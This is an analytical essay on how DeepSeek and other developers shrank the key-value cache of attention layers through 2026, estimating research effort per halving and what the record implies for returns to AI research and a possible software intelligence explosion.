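Each large saving in DeepSeek's series came mainly from a different factor. V2 shortened the entries, V4 merged tokens and V4.1-Flash shared caches between layers. V3.2's small saving came from storing numbers in 8 bits. This fits the idea that researchers use up one source of savings, then move to another, so the cache keeps shrinking even though each source runs low.

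Entry size fits this idea best. Multi-query attention cut it from 16,384 numbers to 256 in 2019. Developers then went back up to 2,048 with GQA-8, and latent attention reduced it to 576. Since 2024, DeepSeek has hardly shortened its entries. V3.2 had to add indexer keys, and V4.1-Flash stores 640 numbers for each entry and its indexer key together, more than V2 stored without an indexer.

Merging tokens fits less well. It saved 2.9 halvings in V4-Flash, but V4.1-Flash lost 2.2 of them. DeepSeek hadn't exhausted this factor. It could merge less because it shared caches between layers. A small or negative number in the table can therefore mean that developers gave up part of an earlier saving to improve quality, as they did when they moved from multi-query to grouped-query attention.

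None of the four factors was new in 2026, because they follow from the formula for cache size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites work from 2024 on reusing caches between layers. If we dated savings by when each idea was first published, some of the 2026 jump would move to 2024, and the pause in between would be shorter. Dating them by release measures how quickly developers put ideas into large models, which depends on engineering and training as well as on finding ideas.

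How much a factor saves also depends on how far a developer pushes it. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has 72 attention layers, nine of which reuse another layer's cache. By Raschka's count, it stores 82,688 bytes per token at 16 bits. If its layers shared no caches or indexers, it would store about 99,000, so sharing saved only a quarter of a halving, compared with the 3.4 halvings V4.1-Flash saved by cutting the number of caches.

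### Decoding speed

The size of the cache in memory is only one measure of progress. The next table shows how much cache data the reference model reads for each new token after a 128,000-token text, at 2 bytes per number, alongside published speed-ups. The V4 row assumes that each layer selects 1,024 entries, as in V4-Pro.

| Design | Data read per new token | Published speed-up | What the published figure covers |
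|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 336 GB | | |
| Multi-query | 5.2 GB | 12-fold over multi-head | Decoder of a small translation model, texts of 128 tokens |
| GQA-8 | 41.9 GB | 5.4-fold over multi-head | All of T5-XXL, on tasks such as summarising and translation |
| Latent attention | 11.8 GB | 1.45-fold over grouped-query | Converted Qwen3-30B-A3B, prompts and answers of 16,000 tokens each |
| Native Sparse Attention | 3.1 GB | 11.6-fold over full attention | Attention alone at 65,536 tokens, calculated from entries read |
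| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 2.8 GB | No single figure | Costs per token on DeepSeek's own service |
| V4's design | 0.42 GB | No single figure | 3.7-fold less arithmetic than V3.2, for all of V4-Pro at one million tokens |
| V4.1-Flash's design | 0.25 GB | No single figure | |

Savings in cache reading did not pause in 2025. After grouped-query attention, latent attention cut reading by 1.8 halvings, DeepSeek Sparse Attention by 2.1, V4's design by 2.7 and V4.1-Flash's design by 0.8. Sparse attention does poorly in the memory table only because it was meant to reduce reading instead of memory.

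The reading column compares all designs under the same conditions. The published speed-ups for GQA-8, latent attention and V4 come from different models, and V4's is a reduction in arithmetic, not a measured time, so their 29-fold product is meaningless.

The speed-up from the same change can vary several-fold with text length alone. Suppose the reference model has 140 GB of weights, serves one user, and takes time proportional to the data it reads. Moving from multi-head attention to GQA-8 then makes it 1.1 times as fast at 8,000 tokens, 2.6 times at 128,000 and 5.9 times at one million. The speed-up also depends on whether it is measured for attention alone or for the whole model. At 128,000 tokens, V4's design reads about 1/800 as much cache as multi-head attention, but the whole model is only 3.4 times as fast because it must also read the weights.

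Hardware can have a larger effect than attention. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate text if communication between chips were the bottleneck. With a common type of network, each token takes at least 14.76 milliseconds, which allows 67 tokens per second. With the much faster links in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, the minimum is 0.82 milliseconds, or about 1,200 tokens per second. These theoretical limits for the same model differ 18-fold, equivalent to halving the time per token more than four times.

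In a similar example, NVIDIA, which sells both products, says V4-Pro achieves 30 times better performance per watt on the GB200 NVL72 than on the older H200 at similar response speeds. If a developer introduced a new attention design and moved to new chips in the same year, much of the gain from the chips would appear to come from attention on a chart of tokens per second.

### How the starting point and end date change the answer

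The case for fishing-out is strongest if multi-query attention counts as a full success. It reached 6 halvings 29 months after the transformer appeared, or about 5 months per halving. The first designs in the memory table to beat it were the hybrids of late 2025, six years later, and they did so by only 0.8 halvings. Even V4.1-Flash's design stores only 2.7 halvings less than multi-query attention at equal precision, so on this view the first idea saved more than twice as many halvings as everything since.

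Multi-query attention is worth taking seriously because its losses in Shazeer's tests were small and DeepSeek's 2026 models again store one entry for all heads, though a longer one.

But most developers of large models chose grouped-query attention. On a server that splits layers by heads between eight chips, each chip needs its own copy of multi-query attention's single key-value head. This reduces the saving in physical memory to 3 halvings, the same as GQA-8, so the apparent loss of 3 halvings in the later move to GQA-8 disappears. By the same measure, latent attention would save 1.2 fewer halvings than GQA-8, unless engineers divide its cache by user. Bytes per token measures the design, and how much memory the design saves in practice depends on the server.

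If multi-query attention counts as an early attempt that most developers passed over, savings have come much faster since 2023 than before. Grouped-query attention came 71 months after the transformer's publication, or 24 months per halving. Latent attention took another 12 months, or 7 per halving. V4 came 23 months later and added another 2.8 halvings, or 8 months per halving. V4.1-Flash's design added one more halving 5 months after that. However, far more people were working on the problem by 2023.

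Time per halving is a better guide than savings per design, because companies decide what goes into each release. V4 and V4.1-Flash, which came from the same company five months apart, save 3.1 and 1.0 halvings relative to the design before each. That looks like a decline, but counted as one step they save 4.1 halvings, more than any other design since 2019.

The end date matters for the same reason. By December 2025, DeepSeek's series had gone 19 months with no architectural saving in memory, and a forecast based on that period would have been badly wrong within five months. A forecast based on the 12 months to September 2026 could overestimate future savings just as badly.

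### One laboratory's record

The 437-fold series comes from a company that made smaller caches a central goal and advertised its progress. Choosing this series after the fact makes a finding of continued savings more likely, because a company whose caches had stopped shrinking would have had less reason to publish such a chart.

Results from other companies' models are mixed. Raschka calculates 24,576 bytes per token for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025. His gallery lists the same figure for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released 11 months later, so this line of models saved no cache memory between the two releases. Moonshot saved 1.3 halvings between Kimi K2.5 and K3, then lost 0.3 of a halving when it added an indexer. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash stores 11,968 bytes per token, but the company's larger GLM-5.4, announced three months later, stores about 95,000.

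Many new models still store about as much cache per token as models did in 2023. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, from April 2026, uses grouped-query attention in all 64 layers and stores 262,144 bytes per token. Of the 138 models in Raschka's latest count, 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, often alongside local or linear layers, and only four use the kinds of attention introduced with V4 and V4.1-Flash. The 2026 savings are therefore limited to the most advanced open designs, which most developers have not yet adopted.

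Tracking the smallest cache from any company would not solve the problem. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, stores 6,144 bytes per token at 16 bits, less than V4-Flash, which came out four months later. But it has only 30 billion parameters and uses attention in only six layers. The smallest cache would ultimately be that of xLSTM 7B, which has no attention layers and no cache that grows with the length of the text. A record of the smallest cache is informative only among models that can do similar work, and few published comparisons show which models can.

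The largest gap in the record is the lack of data on closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the attention designs of their leading models, so outsiders cannot place them in these tables. If one of these companies was already merging tokens or sharing caches between layers in 2025, the pause that year and the jump in 2026 partly reflect when DeepSeek caught up.

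## Did each step take more research effort?

Later savings probably took more research effort than earlier ones, but nobody has measured how much more. The papers behind the later savings list more authors, their experiments use far more computing, and researchers publish many more papers about the cache than they did in 2023. These measures also rise for reasons unrelated to how hard ideas are to find. By rough estimates, savings per person-year were lower in 2024–2026 than in the period up to 2023, by a factor of anywhere from less than two to about fifty.

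### How many people worked on each design?

Shazeer alone wrote the 2019 paper on multi-query attention. The grouped-query attention paper had 6 authors, and the Native Sparse Attention paper had 15. DeepSeek introduced its other designs in reports on whole models, which list staff from across the company, including people who worked on training data and other matters unrelated to attention.

The rise from 1 to 15 authors looks less steady if the series starts with the transformer paper, which had 8 authors, including Shazeer. The full series is then 8, 1, 6, 15. Shazeer also built his models with two existing software libraries, so the author count understates the help he had.

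The average numbers of co-authors and references on AI papers rose between 1983 and 2023, according to the essay *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, which examined 5,186 papers from 12 long-standing journals and conferences and 1,422 widely cited preprints. The essay interprets this as a growing "burden of knowledge", in which researchers have to know more before they can add anything new, so they specialise and work in larger teams. A reader objected that students now have to publish more papers and can do so by joining each other's projects. The essay's author conceded that the original wording was too strong and called the evidence weak.

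An author count also doesn't measure how long each author worked. Fifteen people put in 1.25 person-years if each spends a month on a project, and 15 if each spends a year.

### How latent attention began

The best account of the work behind a single design comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He confirmed that latent attention started with one young researcher, who had summarised how attention designs had developed and then thought of designing an alternative. Liang said the company formed a team that spent months getting the idea to work.

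Most of the effort therefore went into making the idea work rather than finding it. Liang didn't give the size of the team or the exact number of months. Ten people working for six months would be 5 person-years, and twenty working for nine months would be 15.

Experience seems to have mattered less than one might expect if all the easy ideas were gone. Liang described the people behind DeepSeek-V2, the first model with latent attention, as mostly recent graduates and doctoral students near the end of their studies. He also said anyone at the company could use its training chips without approval. That makes it easy to try ideas, but it also means outsiders never hear about most failed attempts.

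### How much computing did the experiments take?

Shazeer trained eight translation models for about 2 hours each and six language models for about 3 hours each, on 32 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. Each chip has two cores, so all 14 models together took about 23 chip-days. Ainslie and colleagues needed about 600 chip-days on the same kind of chip to retrain a model for grouped-query attention. That is 26 times the total for Shazeer's 14 models and 450 times the amount for one of his translation models.

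Chip-days are a poor measure for later designs because chips became faster. An H100 can perform about eight times as many operations per second as a TPUv3, so it is better to count operations. Training takes about 6 operations for each parameter on each token, 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how the parameter should change.

In the main test of Native Sparse Attention by Yuan and colleagues, each token used only 3 billion of the models' 27 billion parameters. With 270 billion training tokens, one run took:

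6 × 3 billion × 270 billion ≈ 4.9 × 10²¹ operations

The sparse and full-attention runs together took 9.7 × 10²¹ operations. The rule used for this count leaves out the work of comparing queries with keys. Including that work would add roughly 80 per cent to the count for the full-attention model, which trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives similar estimates for 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the operations that the original paper's experiments used. The table combines his figures for grouped-query and latent attention with estimates for the other designs.

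| Design | Date | Authors | Operations, in units of 10²¹ | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query | November 2019 | 1 | 0.1 | All 14 models |
| Grouped-query | May 2023 | 6 | 1.9 | Retraining of T5-XXL |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | Company-wide list | 156 | Experiments in the original paper |
| Native Sparse Attention | February 2025 | 15 | 9.7 | Two 27-billion-parameter models |
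| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | September 2025 | Company-wide list | 210 | Continued training of the released model |

Barnett's figure for grouped-query attention matches the compute from 600 TPUv3 chip-days at 30 per cent of peak speed, so it seems to cover only one retraining. Ainslie and colleagues also retrained T5-XXL for multi-query attention and ran several smaller tests. The figure for DeepSeek Sparse Attention assumes 37 billion parameters per token and the 944 billion tokens of the second training stage.

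By this measure, effort rose about 1,600-fold from multi-query to latent attention. It then fell, as the main experiment for Native Sparse Attention used a sixteenth as much computing as the one for latent attention.

### Why computing overstates the rise

Experiments take more computing as models get larger. Ainslie and colleagues' method, for example, always uses 5 per cent of the model's original training steps. Applying it to a model that took ten times as much computing to train therefore takes ten times as much computing, even though the idea is the same and no harder to find. The run for DeepSeek Sparse Attention produced a model that DeepSeek released to the public, so much of it was ordinary product development.

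Researchers also use more computing power when they have more of it. Barnett points out that they could probably have developed the innovations with less than his figures show. Half of the 36 innovations used no more operations than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2.

One way to allow for this general growth is to compare latent attention with Barnett's overall trend. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the number of operations rose 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). At that rate, the number would rise 65-fold over the four and a half years between multi-query and latent attention. Latent attention used about 24 times as many operations as the trend alone would predict.

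However, individual innovations vary so much that this excess may be weak evidence about latent attention in particular. Three months later, DeepSeek researchers published a method for dividing work evenly between the parts of a model, and their experiments took less than a fiftieth as many operations. The cost of experiments also rose more slowly than the number of operations, because computing per dollar improved. Barnett puts that improvement at about 1.3-fold a year, so a 1,600-fold rise in operations over this period corresponds to a roughly 500-fold rise in cost.

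In another respect the figures are too low, because Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers reported for successful innovations. His totals leave out most failed attempts, earlier work that an innovation built on, and later tests by other companies.

### The proposals that large models didn't adopt

Researchers proposed many other ways to make attention more efficient, especially between 2019 and 2023. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) describes an "overwhelming influx" of new variants and says that even specialists might struggle to keep up. Developers of large language models adopted few of these methods at the time.

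*When to Use Efficient Self Attention?* (2023) offers an explanation. It compared several variants with ordinary transformers for text, speech and images, and found that the variants were faster only on inputs much longer than those in the usual tests. On shorter inputs they could be slower, and other layers accounted for much of the total computation. GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it would have gained little from a design that helps only on very long texts.

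Many of these proposals were sound but early. Longformer, from 2020, combined local windows with a few tokens that every other token can attend to, and many models of 2026 also mix local and global attention. Linear attention has also returned in the Kimi and Qwen hybrids. Some of the research effort behind the savings of 2025 and 2026 therefore dates from years earlier, when it seemed to have produced nothing useful.

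A second wave of proposals concerned the cache itself. *Awesome-KV-Cache-Management*, the reading list for a 2024 survey by Haoyang Li and colleagues, has 1 paper from 2022, 3 from 2023 and 47 from 2024 in its sections on selecting tokens, merging them and storing them in fewer bits. These counts overstate the growth somewhat because the list uses the year of formal publication, and at least one of the 2024 papers was available as a preprint in October 2023.

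Another list, *Awesome-KV-Cache-Compression*, included about 150 papers on methods by November 2025, more than 90 of them in its category for discarding or skipping tokens. Only four papers on the list introduced a design in the sequence from multi-query attention to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, or the direct forerunner of one: those on multi-query attention, grouped-query attention, DeepSeek-V2, and YOCO, the 2024 design that V4.1-Flash builds on.

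Developers may use some of the other methods without saying so. But *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why many of them worked in the laboratory but not in real services. Methods such as H2O choose which tokens to delete by how much attention each has received. Most services compute attention with FlashAttention, a fast program that never writes the attention scores to the chip's main memory. To obtain those scores, H2O's original software had to give up FlashAttention and its speed.

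Deleting tokens can also fail to free memory. Services that use paging store the cache in blocks of about 16 tokens, and can reuse a block only when it is completely empty. In Mao and colleagues' example, a method deletes 14,400 of 16,000 tokens, leaving 1,600 scattered over about 1,000 blocks. If their positions are random, only about 185 blocks will be empty, so deleting 90 per cent of the tokens frees less than a fifth of the memory.

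Mao and colleagues solved this in their own method by regularly moving the surviving entries together, which empties whole blocks. On AIME 2025, their model matched the score of full attention with a cache 10.7 times smaller. So an idea that fails in practice may need more engineering, possibly from another team.

Poor comparisons between methods add to the research effort. Singh found that papers report results for different text lengths, chips and measures of quality, and concluded that almost none of the published numbers are "jointly interpretable". A company that wants to use one of these methods has to retest the candidates itself.

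Failed experiments inside companies can take more compute than the successful ones that researchers publish. MiniMax trained the local-layer versions of M2 on up to trillions of tokens before abandoning them. M2 uses 10 billion parameters per token, so one trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²² operations, about six times as many as Yuan and colleagues' two main training runs combined.

Yuan and colleagues report their failures more openly than most researchers. Before settling on Native Sparse Attention, they tried grouping similar keys into clusters, but this required extra computing and regular regrouping, and clusters of unequal size left some chips with more work than others. They also tried choosing blocks with a learned selector and with a simple formula, but both led to a higher loss.

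### When several teams find the same idea

Grouped-query attention had at least three inventors: Ainslie and colleagues, Markus Rabe, and the team behind the Falcon models. Rabe's version was part of Flaxformer, a Google software library that Ainslie and colleagues also used for their experiments, yet they and Rabe duplicated each other's work.

Ainslie and colleagues cite three earlier papers, from 2020, 2022 and 2023, that also grouped attention heads. Those papers aimed to save computation and did not focus on the keys and values that fill the cache.

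If three teams each spend a year on the same design, measured research productivity falls by two thirds because of crowding, not fishing-out. The duplication even suggests that the idea was fairly easy to find, since several teams reached it independently. Duplication has probably increased as more researchers work on the cache, so a count of people or papers would overstate how much harder ideas have become to find.

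### The work of writing fast software

A design saves time only if engineers write programs that run it efficiently on a chip. Yuan and colleagues couldn't reuse FlashAttention's way of loading data for Native Sparse Attention, because it loads the queries of neighbouring tokens together, and with sparse attention these queries may need different blocks of the cache. Their program instead loads the queries of all the heads in a group for a single token, because those queries always use the same blocks.

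This work hardly appears in a count of operations. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Eight of those nine were more efficient ways to do mathematically identical calculations, so their inventors didn't have to train a model to check that quality stayed the same. Some of these innovations still needed a great deal of hardware for brief tests, and all of them needed skilled engineers.

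Software engineering probably takes up a larger share of the effort now than it did in 2019. Multi-query attention needed very little, because Shazeer could get it from the code for multi-head attention by deleting one letter, the index for heads, wherever it applied to keys or values. DeepSeek's recent designs need programs for merging tokens, scoring them, selecting entries and converting 4-bit numbers. A count of authors or training runs therefore misses more of the effort behind the later designs than behind the earlier ones.

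### What AI assistance does to the measure

By 2026, AI systems write and test much of the code that engineers used to write by hand, so a person-year in 2026 isn't equivalent to one in 2019. If AI tools double what each engineer gets done, a team of 10 puts in as much effort as 20 people without them. Counting only the people would understate research effort and make ideas look easier to find than they are.

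AI tools probably don't speed up all parts of research equally. They are well suited to writing fast attention software, because a program can automatically check whether a new version gives the same results and runs faster. Suppose writing such software takes half of a team's time, and AI makes that half ten times as fast. The project then takes 55 per cent as long as before, so the team works less than twice as fast. Large training runs still take as much computing, and their results arrive only at the end.

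Bloom and colleagues measured research effort on chips by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. This method would include money spent on AI, but it too would understate the growth in effort, because the price of AI work has fallen quickly and the same spending buys more each year. Outsiders also can't tell how much AI contributed to DeepSeek-V4 or V4.1-Flash.

### Savings per person-year

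A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on which effort is counted. The low estimate includes only people who worked on designs in the main line, at half a year each. Up to May 2023, that is the 7 people who wrote the multi-query and grouped-query papers. Latent attention is assumed to have had a team of 10. Native Sparse Attention has 15 authors, and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, V4 and V4.1-Flash are assumed to have taken 15 people each.

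The high estimate adds one person-year for every paper on a method outside this line. It assumes 100 such papers up to May 2023, 25 in the following year and 200 after that. The first number is a guess, and the other two extend the counts in the reading lists.

| Period | Halvings saved | Person-years, low | Halvings per 100 person-years, low | Person-years, high | Halvings per 100 person-years, high |
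|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to May 2023, ending with GQA-8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 86 | 104 | 2.9 |
| June 2023 to May 2024, ending with latent attention | 1.8 | 5 | 36 | 30 | 6.0 |
| June 2024 to September 2026, ending with V4.1-Flash | 3.8 | 30 | 13 | 230 | 1.7 |

Between the first and last periods, savings per person-year fall almost sevenfold on the low estimate of effort and less than twofold on the high one. The fall is smaller on the high estimate because it includes, in the first period's effort, the many early proposals that large models didn't adopt. If those were left out but the later papers were still counted, the fall would be about fiftyfold.

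Counting multi-query attention as a full success makes the decline much steeper. On the low estimate, Shazeer halved the cache 6 times in half a person-year, and everyone since has halved it another 2.7 times in 38 person-years, so halvings per person-year fell about 170-fold. Counting AI assistance as research effort would lower recent productivity further. If AI did as much of the work in the last period as people did, both of that period's productivity figures would halve.

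The research effort for the first period should include some of the early proposals, but not all of them. Local windows and linear attention later became useful, but most of the proposals aimed to reduce computation on long inputs, not the size of the cache. If GQA-8 counts as the first success, the true decline is therefore probably larger than twofold and well below fiftyfold.

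## What does this record say about returns to AI research?

The shrinking of the key-value cache doesn't show whether returns to AI research are high enough for progress to speed up by itself, which would require a returns parameter r above 1. For the cache, r ranges from below 1 to about 3, depending on how one counts research effort. Published estimates for AI software in general also fall on both sides of 1. The cache is also an unusual case, because researchers turned to it when long texts made it take up a lot of memory, and it attracts attention because the work succeeded.

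### How progress can speed up despite fishing-out

The returns parameter r is λ divided by β, so crowding (a low λ) and fishing-out (a high β) both lower it. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency twice.

The value 1 becomes important if AI systems take over the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers a fixed stock of chips that runs AI researchers. If A is the efficiency of the AI software, doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Effort S is then proportional to A, and the law of motion becomes:

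growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises as A rises. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares this with a human team of constant size, assuming no crowding (λ = 1).

| β | r | Next doubling, constant human team | Next doubling, AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 times as long | 0.7 times as long |
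| 1 | 1 | 2 times as long | Equally long |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times as long | 2 times as long |

All three rows show fishing-out, since the human team slows down in each. In the first row, the AI researchers multiply faster than ideas get harder to find. If their first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 8.5 and the third 6. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Physical limits would stop this long before then, but the early doublings could still come very quickly.

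Research on computer chips had strong returns despite fishing-out. Its β of 0.2 corresponds to an r of 5 without crowding, even though research productivity fell 18-fold. A falling number of savings per researcher is therefore not evidence that r is below 1.

### Published estimates for AI software

Epoch AI's best data is on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI converted these gains into the additional computing time that would have improved play by the same amount, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting estimate of r was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so values slightly above 1 remain possible.

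The group also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. Its median estimates of r were above 1 in all four fields, but it had only one average growth rate for each and measured effort by the number of paper authors. For the American economy, r is only about 0.25 to 0.32.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models in two ways. Using the number of papers as effort, they got a value above 1, with a 90 per cent interval that also lay above 1. They then used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. They put the yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, at 1.1 for software efficiency (a threefold rise), 1.3 for spending on computing and 0.85 for staff. Computing gets a weight of 0.67, its approximate share of research spending:

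r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Ho and Whitfill warn that software progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If efficiency rose tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same calculation would give an r of 2.0.

Both methods also leave out ideas from outside the group whose effort they count. For example, the residual connections in language models draw heavily on work in computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

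A shortage of computing for experiments would have the opposite effect. If the number of AI researchers grows while computing stays fixed, only one of the two research inputs grows, and with Ho and Whitfill's weights the effective r falls to a third of its value, or about 0.3 in the OpenAI example. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a more general formula in which the ease of replacing computing with labour can vary. If labour is a poor replacement, additional AI researchers would mostly wait for experiments to finish.

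Davidson and Houlden (2025) of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, use a wide range for r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from about 0.4 to 3.6. The range involves a good deal of judgement. One reader objected that precise-looking forecasts could hide how much of the analysis is guesswork. For instance, half the inputs to the estimate of how much automation would speed up research came from asking five employees of AI companies.

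### The calculation for the cache

The simplest calculation of r divides the 8.8 halvings in DeepSeek's 437-fold reduction by the number of times cumulative effort doubled. If effort rose 100-fold, it doubled 6.6 times, and r is about 1.3. If effort rose 1,000-fold, it doubled 10 times, and r is about 0.9. So r is above 1 only if effort grew less than 437-fold.

The estimate of r also depends on how the gain is measured. At equal numerical precision, the cache shrinks 122-fold, so r is 1.0 if effort rose 100-fold. Adjusting for model depth as well lowers the reduction to 51-fold and r to 0.9.

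The next table uses the rough effort estimates for the main designs and covers the period from GQA-8 in May 2023 to V4.1-Flash in September 2026. Over this period, the reference model's cache shrank 51-fold at equal precision. The last column instead uses the cost of decoding for 32 users with 100,000 tokens each. This fell only about 8-fold, even with 4-bit storage, because the chips still have to read the model's weights.

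| What counts as effort | Growth in cumulative effort | r for cache size | r for decoding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the main designs | 11-fold | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus all other papers on efficient attention | 3.5-fold | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| The same, without the other papers from before May 2023 | 75-fold | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Operations in the main experiments | 190-fold | 0.75 | 0.4 |

Adding papers can raise r, because r depends on how many times effort has doubled. The second row includes early proposals, which make the later proportional increase in effort smaller. The operations row leaves out experiments for V4 and V4.1-Flash, and including them would lower r further.

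Decoding cost is more relevant than cache size to self-accelerating progress, because a model that is cheaper to run lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. A smaller cache helps only as far as it lowers the total decoding cost, so even an r of 3 for cache size would not imply runaway progress.

We also can't separate fishing-out from crowding using these values. An r of 1.6 could mean a β of 0.6 with no crowding, or a β of 0.3 with a λ of one half. In the second case, ideas get harder to find half as quickly, and duplicated work accounts for the rest.

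### Why the cache may be unrepresentative

The cache is an attractive example partly because it has shrunk so much. Suppose ten lines of research each receive 100 times as much effort, and efficiency doubles five times on average but 8.8 times in the best line. The average r is then 0.75, and the best line's is 1.3. Someone who picks the most impressive line after seeing the results will overestimate the returns to research, even if every number is correct.

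Researchers also had little reason to work on the cache while texts were short. With multi-head attention, the reference model's cache takes 5.4 GB at 2,048 tokens, the limit of GPT-3, while weights like those of Llama-3-70B take 140 GB. Halving the cache would reduce the data read for a single user by only 2 per cent at that length, but by 35 per cent at 128,000 tokens. Much of the progress since 2023 may therefore come from ideas that were available earlier but not yet worth developing, and returns in such a period can be unusually high.

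Hardware contributed too. Lower-precision formats account for 1.8 of DeepSeek's 8.8 halvings, and faster chips made it affordable to test designs in large models. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, r would be lower if software improved but hardware didn't.

Chip makers have also worked on the memory bottleneck. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, but the difference between them suggests that newer hardware is better suited to tasks such as reading a large cache.

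The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly, offers a cleaner record because contestants must reach a fixed level of accuracy and so can't gain speed by accepting a worse model. They cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records, a 32-fold improvement. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, considers such public challenges especially useful when the task resembles real AI research. In a July report, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, halving the time again would cost about $170,000, and more if ideas keep getting harder to find. There is no comparable estimate of what it costs to shrink the cache at constant quality.

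### Depletion or replenishment?

On one reading, researchers are using up a fixed stock of ideas. The savings of 2026 would then be the last large ones, found by larger teams at greater expense.

On the other reading, progress also creates new opportunities. For example, latent attention made it easier to select single tokens, and the indexer that selects them then became a target for further savings.

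If depletion dominates, r should fall over time. Whether it fell here depends on how we estimate effort. If we count only people on the main designs, r was 1.4 for the step from GQA-8 to latent attention and 1.8 for the steps from there to V4.1-Flash. If we include all the other papers, r fell from 5.0 to 2.7.

Cache savings could also run out without slowing AI research as a whole. If every line of research allowed eight halvings and then stopped, researchers could keep up the total pace by moving to new lines. The cache could also keep shrinking while total progress slowed, if good researchers had left more important problems to work on it. Whether AI research in general is being depleted or replenished depends on how quickly new lines of research appear, and a single line can't show that.

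### AI agents as apple pickers

Estimates of r from human research may not apply when AI does the work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. Humans are slower but can reach the whole tree. Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach, H and R the money spent on humans and robots, and p and q the rates at which they find apples. Then:

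apples remaining = h × e^(−pH − qR) + (1 − h) × e^(−pH)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones. For example, suppose the robot reaches 40 per cent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a human. With p set to 1 per million dollars, the model gives:

| Budget | Picked by robots alone | Picked by humans alone |
|---|---|---|
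| $100,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $500,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $1 million | 40% | 63% |
| $2 million | 40% | 86% |

Robots do much better at first, but spending more than $500,000 on them adds almost nothing. The best plan for a budget of $1 million is to spend about $179,000 on robots and the rest on humans, which picks 71 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty's general point is that although one agent may be as good as one human, two agents aren't as good as two humans.

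In the apple model, each generation of AI brings a jump in progress followed by sharply diminishing returns, whereas in the usual argument about r, AI researchers completely replace human ones. A constant r can describe the human work, but the returns to additional agents fall towards zero until a better model arrives. Progress sustains itself only if each generation's improvements raise the next generation's reach by more than the previous increase. Whether this happens depends on how many ideas lie just above the current reach.

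The evidence from early 2026 fits this picture fairly well. In an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a training program in two days and found about 20 that worked, which together cut training time by around 11 per cent. Most of these changes were adjustments, such as changes to numerical settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two changes credited to AI systems saved about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, while Muon, a training method that people developed, saved 21 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before running out of improvements.

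METR's July tests on the speedrun point to the same conclusion. METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and estimated expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000. An expenditure horizon is roughly the budget above which people make more progress than agents for the same money.

For the cache, the easiest improvements for AI agents to find are probably faster programs for existing designs, since an agent can test these in minutes. Google's AlphaEvolve made a program used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster. New kinds of attention are probably harder to find, because a design that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Cunningham and Shetty think training methods for large models are hard for agents for the same reason. Their model doesn't include human discoveries that create new easy improvements, but they expect this to happen in practice. A new attention design that needs new software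 is one example.

### Is AI as a whole getting cheaper more slowly?

Prices reflect all sources of efficiency, so using them avoids judging AI research by one component. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. The cost per question of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

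DeepSeek's cache shrank 8.6-fold a year between November 2023 and September 2026, more slowly than these prices fell. Since a smaller cache lowers only part of the cost, much of the price decline must have other causes, such as better chips, smaller models that match older large ones, and lower profit margins.

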